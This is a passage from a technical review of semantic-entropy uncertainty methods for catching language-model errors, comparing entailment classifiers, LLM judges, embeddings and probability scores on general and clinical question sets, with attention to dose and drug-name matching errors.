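An example with 100 questions shows how large the effect can be. On 60 questions, the samples agree and the answer is right. On 20, the samples clearly disagree and the answer is wrong. The last 20 are dose questions like the one above, where the answer is wrong but a false merge brings the entropy to zero. The true AUROC is 0.75, because half the wrong answers have higher entropy than the right ones and the other half tie with them. But if the same entailment model marks the answers, it counts the dose answers as right, which raises measured accuracy from 60% to 80% and measured AUROC to 1.

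False splits can also inflate the result, a risk described earlier for the women's health study.

Using a different judge removes this problem but doesn't guarantee a fair test. Santilli and colleagues compared seven ways of marking answers, using eight uncertainty methods, four language models and four question sets. When they marked answers by word overlap or embedding similarity, using an answer's length as its uncertainty score did about as well as some real methods. When a language model did the marking, length ranked last. Several of the overlap measures penalise long answers, and some uncertainty scores also rise with length, so the marks and the scores can agree for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

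They recommend a language model as the judge because it agreed best with human annotators on 450 answers. They warn against using the same model in the uncertainty method, though they expect a limited effect because the judge makes few mistakes. That expectation is based on general questions, and mistakes may be more common with doses or mutation names. It would be useful to have a specialist mark some of the zero-entropy answers that the judge marked right, since that group would contain all 20 hidden errors in the example above.

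### Experiments that change the entailment model

The arithmetic implies that a better entailment model should give a better uncertainty score, as long as the samples contain disagreements. Luo and colleagues tried five entailment models in their method for long answers. The table shows the Pearson correlation between uncertainty and factuality for each model, where more negative is better.

| Entailment model | Biographies | LongFact |
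|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-base | −0.632 | −0.328 |
| BART-large | −0.668 | −0.345 |
| RoBERTa-large | −0.685 | −0.358 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | −0.708 | −0.370 |
| GPT-5 | −0.735 | −0.405 |

The entailment models rank in the same order on both question sets. Replacing the smallest classifier with DeBERTa-v3-large improved the correlation on biographies by 0.076, and using GPT-5 instead added another 0.027. Both gains are small compared with the 0.196 difference between the full method and the version that doesn't treat neutral sentences specially. Changing the entailment model also changes which sentences the method skips or splits, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of accuracy in individual comparisons. The paper doesn't state explicitly that all five models scored the same samples, though that would be the natural way to run the test.

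In a second experiment, larger entailment models brought no benefit. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, calculated semantic entropy with three sizes of DeBERTa on 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The AUROC was 0.501 with 70 million parameters, 0.512 with 184 million and 0.511 with 435 million, all close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. In a separate comparison, grouping the answers with an NLI model instead of by word overlap raised the AUROC by only 0.014, within the margin of error.

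The quality of the entailment model may still matter. When Liu grouped ten samples for each of 790 TruthfulQA questions by word overlap, 40% of the questions produced only one group, leaving no disagreements for a better classifier to find. The correctness labels were also noisy. They came from a language model that agreed only moderately with TruthfulQA's own answers (kappa = 0.487), and random marking errors pull AUROC towards 0.5.

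How answers are grouped can still matter a great deal on ordinary questions. *SINdex* (2025) groups answers using sentence embeddings instead of entailment. On TriviaQA answers from Llama 2 13B, its AUROC ranged from 0.726 to 0.814 depending on the clustering algorithm. Requiring a similarity above 0.95 before merging answers lowered the AUROC because it separated answers that meant the same thing in different words. Hoche and colleagues' trained comparison model, described earlier, also brought a large improvement.

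### Wrong answers that every sample repeats

If a language model repeats the same error in every sample, such as 50 mg when the correct dose is 5 mg, the entropy is zero even with a perfect entailment model. A false merge of the two doses can also bring the entropy to zero, but the user can detect it by reading the samples, which contain both doses. Detecting the repeated error requires an outside source or a different kind of signal.

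Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, separately examined questions whose answers all fell into one group. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on these questions because it was zero for all of them. The researchers report that nearly half of such answers were wrong in some datasets. Error rates for each dataset can be estimated from their precision-recall figures, because a constant score's figure equals the share of answers in the target class. If the target class is correct answers, about 44% of Qwen3-8B's single-group answers were wrong on a set of Chinese questions and about 25% on TriviaQA, compared with about 23% and 14% for a larger model, ERNIE-21B. Some of these groups may contain false merges, so the share of truly repeated errors could be lower.

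Ma and colleagues' own score, which uses the language model's raw logits for the words it generated, had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67 on the same questions. The model's outputs therefore still contained some information about errors that comparing the meanings of the samples couldn't recover.

TruthfulQA is designed to provoke this kind of error. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) drew five samples per question and grouped them with DeBERTa-v3-large. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.58 for Qwen2-7B, and between 0.55 and 0.60 across four models. In their detailed analysis, the average entropy was 0.060 for correct answers and 0.115 for wrong ones, out of a maximum of 1.61 for five samples. Both kinds of answer were usually very consistent, though wrong answers were slightly less so.

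This result doesn't directly test what a perfect NLI classifier would achieve, because the one that grouped the answers may have merged some that disagreed. But the questions themselves seem to be a large part of the problem. In the same paper, asking Qwen2-7B whether an answer was true, which requires no grouping, gave an AUROC of 0.48 on TruthfulQA and 0.93 to 0.95 on three other question sets.

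The training that turns a language model into a chatbot may make repeated answers more common. Liu found that Qwen3-14B's answers formed a single group on 1.0% of questions before this training and 28.5% after it, but the rates for four other trained models ranged from 0.5% to 5.5%. Agreement between samples may therefore be weaker evidence of knowledge in some chatbots than in others.

More samples from the same model add little when it repeats its mistakes. Chejarla (2026), in *Anchor and Check*, tested this with eight models and 6,000 questions. The study mostly compared numbers, option letters and short answers by exact match after minor cleaning. Doubling the samples from five to ten raised semantic entropy's average AUROC only from 0.824 to 0.829. Taking some of the samples from another developer's model, without increasing the total, raised it by between 0.017 and 0.040. A second model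 helps when it makes different mistakes, but not when both models share a misconception.

### Clinical questions with easy matching

Researchers can test uncertainty scores in medicine with almost no matching errors by using multiple-choice questions. Software groups the answers by the letter of the chosen option, so no entailment model is needed to check whether two drug names mean the same thing.

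In *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA*, Fazla, Testoni and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 1,680 questions about medical images, such as X-rays and microscope slides, and sampled ten answers to each. Semantic entropy's AUROC ranged from 0.508 to 0.658. The models answered only 34% to 47% of the questions correctly, and their uncertainty was least informative on the types of image where they were least accurate.

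The probability of the chosen option's letter usually predicted errors at least as well as semantic entropy, and it needs only one answer. For the best model, letter probability had an AUROC of 0.720, compared with 0.658 for semantic entropy. When Fazla and colleagues replaced the correct option with "None of the options is correct", accuracy fell sharply but uncertainty barely changed. The models chose wrong options about as consistently as they had chosen answers before the change.

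Semantic entropy did better on text questions. In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2025) tested ten open models on 1,810 questions from 11 clinical specialties, again grouping answers by option. Semantic entropy was the best method overall, though its quality varied between specialties and it separated right from wrong answers less well on harder types of question. The scores could be informative even when a model's accuracy was low. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, was among the least accurate, but its entropy separated right from wrong answers better than any other model's.

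Weak uncertainty scores in medicine are therefore not always caused by entailment errors. Better matching could hardly have improved the scores on the image questions. But option letters also avoid the difficulty of matching free-text answers, so the good results on text questions don't show how well semantic entropy would work if a general NLI model had to distinguish 5 mg from 50 mg.

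## Repairing or replacing the general entailment model

False merges, such as treating 5 mg and 50 mg as the same dose, need different repairs from false splits, such as treating Coumadin and warfarin as different drugs. A change that reduces one kind of error can easily increase the other.

### Adapting the classifier

The most direct repair is to train the classifier further on sentence pairs from the field. In medicine, training on MedNLI greatly improved the 2018 networks' accuracy on clinical pairs. This training probably helps most with false splits, because many MedNLI pairs depend on abbreviations and background facts. It is less likely to help with doses, because clinicians wrote a new sentence for each label, so few pairs differ by only one number.

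Developers could make more suitable training pairs from the language model's own answers. Changing a dose or a mutation in an answer creates a pair that should stay separate, and replacing a brand name with the generic name from a drug dictionary creates one that should merge. The best evidence for this kind of training comes from general questions, where Hoche and colleagues' purpose-trained comparison model greatly improved semantic entropy.

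Recalibration takes less work but does less. Temperature scaling never changes which label is most probable, so it leaves Kuhn and colleagues' groups unchanged. To change the groups, a user has to replace the most-probable-label rule with a threshold, such as merging two answers only if the entailment probability is above 0.9 in both directions. A few hundred labelled pairs are enough to choose the threshold. Moving it can reduce either wrong merges or missed ones, but it can't correct a classifier that ranks the pairs in the wrong order. If the classifier gives the two doses an entailment probability of 0.95 and the two drug names 0.30, any threshold low enough to merge the drug names also merges the doses.

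Using the three-way entailment probability restores the neutral class, which stops irrelevant text from counting as support. This requires no extra computation, but it doesn't help when the classifier confidently labels two different doses as entailment.

Simple rules can handle some errors without any training. In their biography experiment, Farquhar and colleagues used a rule instead of the classifier to handle GPT-4's refusals to answer. If more than half of the answers contained "not available", "not provided", "unknown" or "unclear", they set the uncertainty to its maximum. A similar rule could keep two answers apart if they give different amounts of the same drug. It would have to convert units, since 0.5 g and 500 mg are the same dose, and it would catch only the differences its developers thought of.

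### A check before use

Before relying on an uncertainty score, users can measure false merges (groups that mix meanings) and false splits (separate groups that share a meaning) on their own language model's answers. The method of Penny-Dimri and colleagues is a good starting point because it showed specialists the correct answer alongside the groups of sampled answers. But it is better to count the two errors separately, because each needs a different repair.

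Labelling pairs of answers is simpler than assessing whole groups. If a user picks pairs at random, most will be easy matches, so it is better to label some that the classifier merged and some that it separated. The table shows an invented result for 150 pairs of each kind.

| Classifier's decision | Share of all pairs | Wrong decisions in the sample | Errors as a share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
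| Merged | 80% | 6 of 150 (4%) | 3.2% (false merges) |
| Separated | 20% | 45 of 150 (30%) | 6.0% (false splits) |

The classifier missed 19% of the real differences in meaning, while it wrongly split only 7% of the equivalent pairs. Its merges were still 96% correct, partly because only 17.2% of all pairs differed in meaning (the 3.2% it wrongly merged and the 14% it rightly separated). The missed differences are the main concern for a system that answers when uncertainty is low.

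The estimate is also rough. With 6 errors in 150 merged pairs, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 8%, so the share of missed differences could be roughly 9% to 33%. It helps to sample only one or two pairs per question, because ten answers to one question make 45 pairs that may all contain the same mistake.

A general sample may include very few pairs that differ only in a dose or a mutation, so such pairs need a separate test. If a classifier makes no mistakes on 20 of them, its true error rate could still be as high as 14%. If it makes none on 100, the limit falls to about 3%. The people labelling the pairs also need to know how the answers will be used, because that determines which details matter.

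### Language models as judges

A general language model can replace the classifier. Farquhar and colleagues give the model a question and two possible answers, and ask whether the first answer "semantically entails" the second. The model can reply with entailment, contradiction or neutral. They considered Llama 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and DeBERTa, and chose GPT-3.5 for sentence-length answers because its judgements agreed well with human raters' and led to good error detection. They chose DeBERTa for biographies, and say its good performance is unsurprising because the claims and the new answers were both fairly short.

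The comparisons described earlier are also mixed. GPT-5 did somewhat better than the best small classifier in Luo and colleagues' experiment, but GPT-4o-mini made more false splits than the NLI classifier in McCabe and colleagues' study. A language model contains more medical knowledge than DeBERTa, but it can apply the two-way test too strictly.

The most detailed clinical example is *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy* (Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues, 2026). The researchers put 706 questions about medical images to GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Each model answered every question 15 times at temperature 1 and then judged which of its own answers were equivalent. The researchers discarded questions whose answers had high entropy and measured accuracy on the rest, using a separate answer sampled at temperature 0.1. A medical student marked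 the answers, and two radiologists decided the uncertain cases.

| Maximum entropy allowed | GPT-4o, questions kept | GPT-4o, accuracy | GPT-4.1, questions kept | GPT-4.1, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 706 | 51.7% | 706 | 54.8% |
| 0.6 | 499 (70.7%) | 65.9% | 626 (88.7%) | 60.4% |
| 0.3 | 334 (47.3%) | 76.3% | 499 (70.7%) | 68.3% |

The table lists 65.9% and 68.3% where the paper prints 62.9% and 63.8%, but the paper's stated gains and its results for the two separate question sets both imply the table's figures.

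With the stricter limit, GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 24.6 percentage points. The filter removed 262 of its 341 wrong answers, along with 110 of its 365 right ones. But much of the gain came from a change in the mix of questions. GPT-4o was right 81.6% of the time when asked what type of scan an image was, and the filter kept 114 of those 125 questions. It was right only 13.6% of the time when asked about abnormalities in one of the two question sets, and the filter kept only 11 of those 125. If only the mix had changed, and not the accuracy within each type of question, overall accuracy would have risen to about 69%. The filter is better at removing the types of question that GPT-4o often gets wrong than at removing the wrong answers within each type.

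The stricter limit also allows more disagreement than it seems to. Wienholt and colleagues use base-10 logarithms, so the maximum entropy for 15 answers is 1.18. If nine answers give one diagnosis and six give another, the entropy is 0.292, which is low enough for the system to answer. They advise choosing the limit separately for each model and application.

Entailment checks made up most of the cost. Comparing every pair of 15 answers in both directions takes 210 checks, which cost about $0.61 per question at $10 per million tokens. Generating the answers cost about $0.11. Kuhn and colleagues' method compares each new answer with one member of each group, so when all the answers agree it would need 28 checks, costing about $0.08. Running the checks in parallel kept the estimated total time to about six seconds.

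### When the judge shares the model's mistakes

Using the same model to answer and to judge is convenient, but its mistakes in the two roles may be related. A model that can't answer a question reliably can still judge its answers correctly. If some of its sampled answers give a dose of 5 mg and others 50 mg, it can still label them as different, so the entropy is high, as it should be.

Having a language model judge whether its own answers are equivalent is dangerous when the model treats two different things as interchangeable. If it confuses hydroxyzine with hydralazine, it may alternate between them in its answers and then judge those answers equivalent, which gives an entropy of zero even though the answers name two different drugs. A judge from another developer would help, unless it confuses them too.

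On abnormalities, the filter with the stricter limit kept 31 of the 125 questions, and GPT-4.1 was wrong on 28 of them. Its accuracy on these low-entropy questions was therefore 9.7%, slightly below the 12.8% it got on all 125. GPT-4.1 may have repeated the same wrong finding 15 times, or it may have put different findings in the same group. It is hard to tell which from the scores alone. Reading the samples would show which, but the paper doesn't report such a check. It suggests using a separate, clinically validated entailment model, and Penny-Dimri and colleagues similarly suggest that language models trained for the field could improve the groups, but neither study tested its suggestion.

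### Models trained to check claims against documents

Claim checkers, a middle option between a small NLI classifier and a large language model, estimate whether a document supports a claim. Zha and colleagues' AlignScore (2023) has 355 million parameters and was trained on 4.7 million examples from seven tasks, including NLI, paraphrasing and fact verification. It splits a long document into chunks, scores each sentence of the claim against the chunk that best supports it, and averages the scores. Tang, Laban and Durrett's MiniCheck (2024) was trained partly on synthetic examples written by GPT-4, some of which require combining facts from several sentences. Its best version has 770 million parameters and matched GPT-4's accuracy on a collection of fact-checking datasets at about 1/400 of the cost.

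These models suit methods like SelfCheckGPT and LUQ, which compare one sentence with a whole sample. They should handle long premises better than a classifier trained on single sentences, and MiniCheck's training covers cases where a sample gives a birthplace in one sentence and a birth year in another. MiniCheck labels each claim either supported or unsupported, so a claim that the sample doesn't mention counts as unsupported.

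These checkers are less suited to grouping short answers, because "Paris" is neither a document nor a complete claim. Their published results measure how well they judge whether a document supports a claim, not how well they predict a language model's errors from its samples. A checker trained on general documents might still miss the difference between G12C and G12D.

Claim checkers have a bigger advantage when a trusted document, such as a clinical guideline, is available. Comparing an answer with the guideline can reveal a mistake that the language model repeats in every sample. Wienholt and colleagues say that bringing the risk close to zero would require limiting a system to vetted questions and answers, for example by retrieving them from guidelines.

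### Replacing entailment with embeddings

Embedding methods compare the vectors for two answers, usually by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. Grewal and colleagues define uncertainty as one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of answers. This measure reduces false splits. The pair about mitochondria that failed the two-way entailment test has a similarity of 0.974, the pair about mammals 0.927 and the pair about heating ice 0.893.

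The same tolerance is a problem for doses. Suppose five answers say "Give 5 mg twice a day" and five say "Give 50 mg twice a day", with a similarity of 0.98 between the two sentences. Of the 45 pairs, 25 compare different doses, so the uncertainty is 25 × 0.02 / 45, or 0.011. If five answers instead name Coumadin and five name warfarin, with a similarity of 0.80, the uncertainty is 0.111. These similarities are invented but plausible, and they would give the harmless difference in drug name ten times the uncertainty of the dangerous difference in dose.

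Raveendran and colleagues' Embedding Semantic Entropy groups answers using embeddings instead. For each possible number of groups, it picks one of the answers as the centre of each group and assigns the other answers to the nearest centre. It rejects groupings that are too loose, then chooses among the rest by comparing how compact the groups are with how far apart they are. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the four language models that Raveendran and colleagues tested. DeBERTa formed the groups for ordinary semantic entropy.

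| Question set | Semantic entropy | Embedding Semantic Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.782 | 0.792 |
| SQuAD | 0.736 | 0.745 |
| Natural Questions | 0.738 | 0.748 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 0.849 | 0.853 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.827 | 0.820 |
| Average | 0.786 | 0.791 |

The embedding method's gains are smaller than the standard deviations of the individual results, which are about 0.02 to 0.04, and it had the advantage of thresholds tuned on marked answers. It did worse only on SVAMP, where the answers are numbers, and only for three of the four models. The differences are too small to prove much, but they don't suggest that embeddings are better at distinguishing numbers such as 5 and 50.

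The method might still separate the two doses, but for an unhelpful reason. Raveendran and colleagues describe it as putting all the answers in one group only if their embeddings are nearly identical, and otherwise looking for at least two groups. So if the samples contain just two wordings, it should separate them whether they differ in meaning, like "5 mg" and "50 mg", or name the same drug, like "Coumadin" and "warfarin".

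Replacing DeBERTa does not remove the influence of general NLI data, because the embeddings come from a supervised version of SimCSE, which learned from entailment and contradiction pairs in SNLI and MultiNLI. Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan (2024), in *CSS*, describe an older method that takes its text features from CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, which probably taught it little about doses. The CLIP method was also slower than the NLI method, taking about 2.3 seconds per pair of answers instead of 1.2.

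*HEDGE* compared grouping answers by embeddings with grouping them by NLI, using questions about radiology and endoscopy images. Embeddings often worked better on short answers, while NLI did better on sentence-length answers and for LLaVA-Med, one of the three models tested. Asking for concise labels also gave clearer groups than asking for one full sentence, so changing the prompt may be worth trying before changing the entailment model. *HEDGE* chose its similarity threshold to maximise AUROC, so the embedding method also needed answers marked right or wrong.

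Some researchers' marking methods could hide the problem with doses. Grewal et al. and Ao et al. count an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score, which measures the longest sequence of words it shares with the reference, is above 0.3. If the reference is "5 mg", the answer "50 mg" shares one of two words with it, so it scores 0.5 and counts as correct. An uncertainty score that rightly flagged this answer would be rated lower as a result.

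### Combining embeddings with NLI

Hybrid methods use low-compute comparisons for easy pairs and the classifier for the rest. *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) first groups identical answers, then merges pairs whose embedding similarity is above 0.92. It scores the remaining pairs with a large DeBERTa model and finally rechecks borderline cases. The table shows AUROCs on 500 questions from each set. The last column is an embedding score based on Grewal and colleagues' work.

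| Questions | Language model | Semantic entropy | With hybrid groups | Embeddings only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, passage supplied | Llama 3 8B | 0.614 | 0.730 | 0.755 |
| SQuAD, passage supplied | Qwen3 14B | 0.533 | 0.706 | 0.702 |
| SQuAD, no passage | Llama 3 8B | 0.766 | 0.800 | 0.728 |
| SQuAD, no passage | Qwen3 14B | 0.669 | 0.701 | 0.634 |
| TriviaQA | Llama 3 8B | 0.828 | 0.870 | 0.838 |
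| TriviaQA | Qwen3 14B | 0.817 | 0.833 | 0.807 |

The hybrid groups improved semantic entropy in all six cases, while embeddings alone beat it in only three. The largest gains came when the models had the passage, but errors were rare in those cases, so the AUROCs are noisier. Asking the model whether its answer was true did about as well as the hybrid on TriviaQA, with AUROCs of 0.864 and 0.849, but much worse on SQuAD with the passage.

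The order of the steps is risky for specialised answers. Two doses with an embedding similarity above 0.92 merge before the classifier compares them. The final step may not undo the merge, even if the classifier would detect a contradiction, because Tong and colleagues limit that step to pairs with a low contradiction score. In medicine, it would be safer to let a contradiction or a mismatched number block any merge.

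### Using probabilities alone

A score can also avoid comparing answers. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Probabilities Are All You Need*, propose a score called PRO that uses only the probabilities of the K most likely answers in the sample:

PRO = −ln p_K − the sum of p_i × ln(p_i / p_K) over i = 1 to K

Here p_1 is the probability of the most likely answer and p_K is the lowest probability included. The score leaves out answers with probabilities below a cutoff, which the researchers chose for each model and question set using about 100 marked questions. With K = 1, PRO is −ln p_1.

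Across five models and three question sets, PRO had an average AUROC of 0.739, compared with 0.715 for the top answer's probability and 0.618 for semantic entropy. The semantic entropy figure is probably too low because, as in Qiu and Miikkulainen's tests, the answers were not random samples. Lin and colleagues' degree score, which averaged 0.695, is a fairer NLI baseline because it used random samples. On SciQ, the only science set, PRO averaged 0.745, the degree score 0.708 and semantic entropy 0.587. These tests also used the lenient ROUGE-L rule to mark answers.

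PRO's formula is a lower bound on entropy only if the K answers are all different, but the paper's lists of answers contain repeats. For a question about the sixth US president, "John Quincy Adams" appears three times with a probability of 0.455 each time, so the probabilities add up to more than 1. The paper gives this question a score of 0.404. Counting each answer once would give 1.36. The published score depends partly on how often the search returns the same text.

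Probability scores can't falsely merge two doses, because they never merge answers. If a model gives "5 mg" and "50 mg" a probability of 0.5 each, the top answer's score is 0.69, which correctly indicates doubt. But "Coumadin" and "warfarin", two names for the same drug, also get 0.69 with the same probabilities. Using probabilities alone is like using an entailment model that treats every difference in wording as a difference in meaning, which is safer for doses but produces many false splits. These scores also require access to token probabilities.

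### Costs and evidence

The costs below are for ten sampled answers unless stated otherwise, and leave out the cost of generating them.

| Remedy | Labelled data needed | Cost per question | Evidence in specialised fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the classifier on the field's NLI pairs | Thousands of pairs (MedNLI has 14,049) | 18 to 90 runs of a small classifier | Much higher accuracy on MedNLI, which does not measure uncertainty |
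| Choose a new merge threshold | A few hundred pairs | No extra runs | No direct test in the studies above |
| Use the three-way entailment probability | None | No extra runs | Slightly better ranking of science and geography claims |
| Use a language model as judge | None, but a few hundred pairs to check it | About $0.61 for 15 answers in Wienholt and colleagues' study | Useful scores in women's health and radiology, without a comparison with an NLI classifier |
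| Use a claim checker | None | 80 runs to score eight sentences | Tests on documents, not on agreement between samples |
| Compare embeddings | None for a simple average; marked answers to tune groups | 10 runs of a small encoder | About equal to NLI on BioASQ; mixed results on medical images |
| Combine embeddings and NLI | Labelled examples to set several thresholds | 10 encoder runs, plus NLI for the remaining pairs | General questions only in Tong and colleagues' tests |
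| Use probabilities alone | None for the top answer; about 100 marked questions for PRO | No comparisons | Better than NLI scores on SciQ, with lenient marking |
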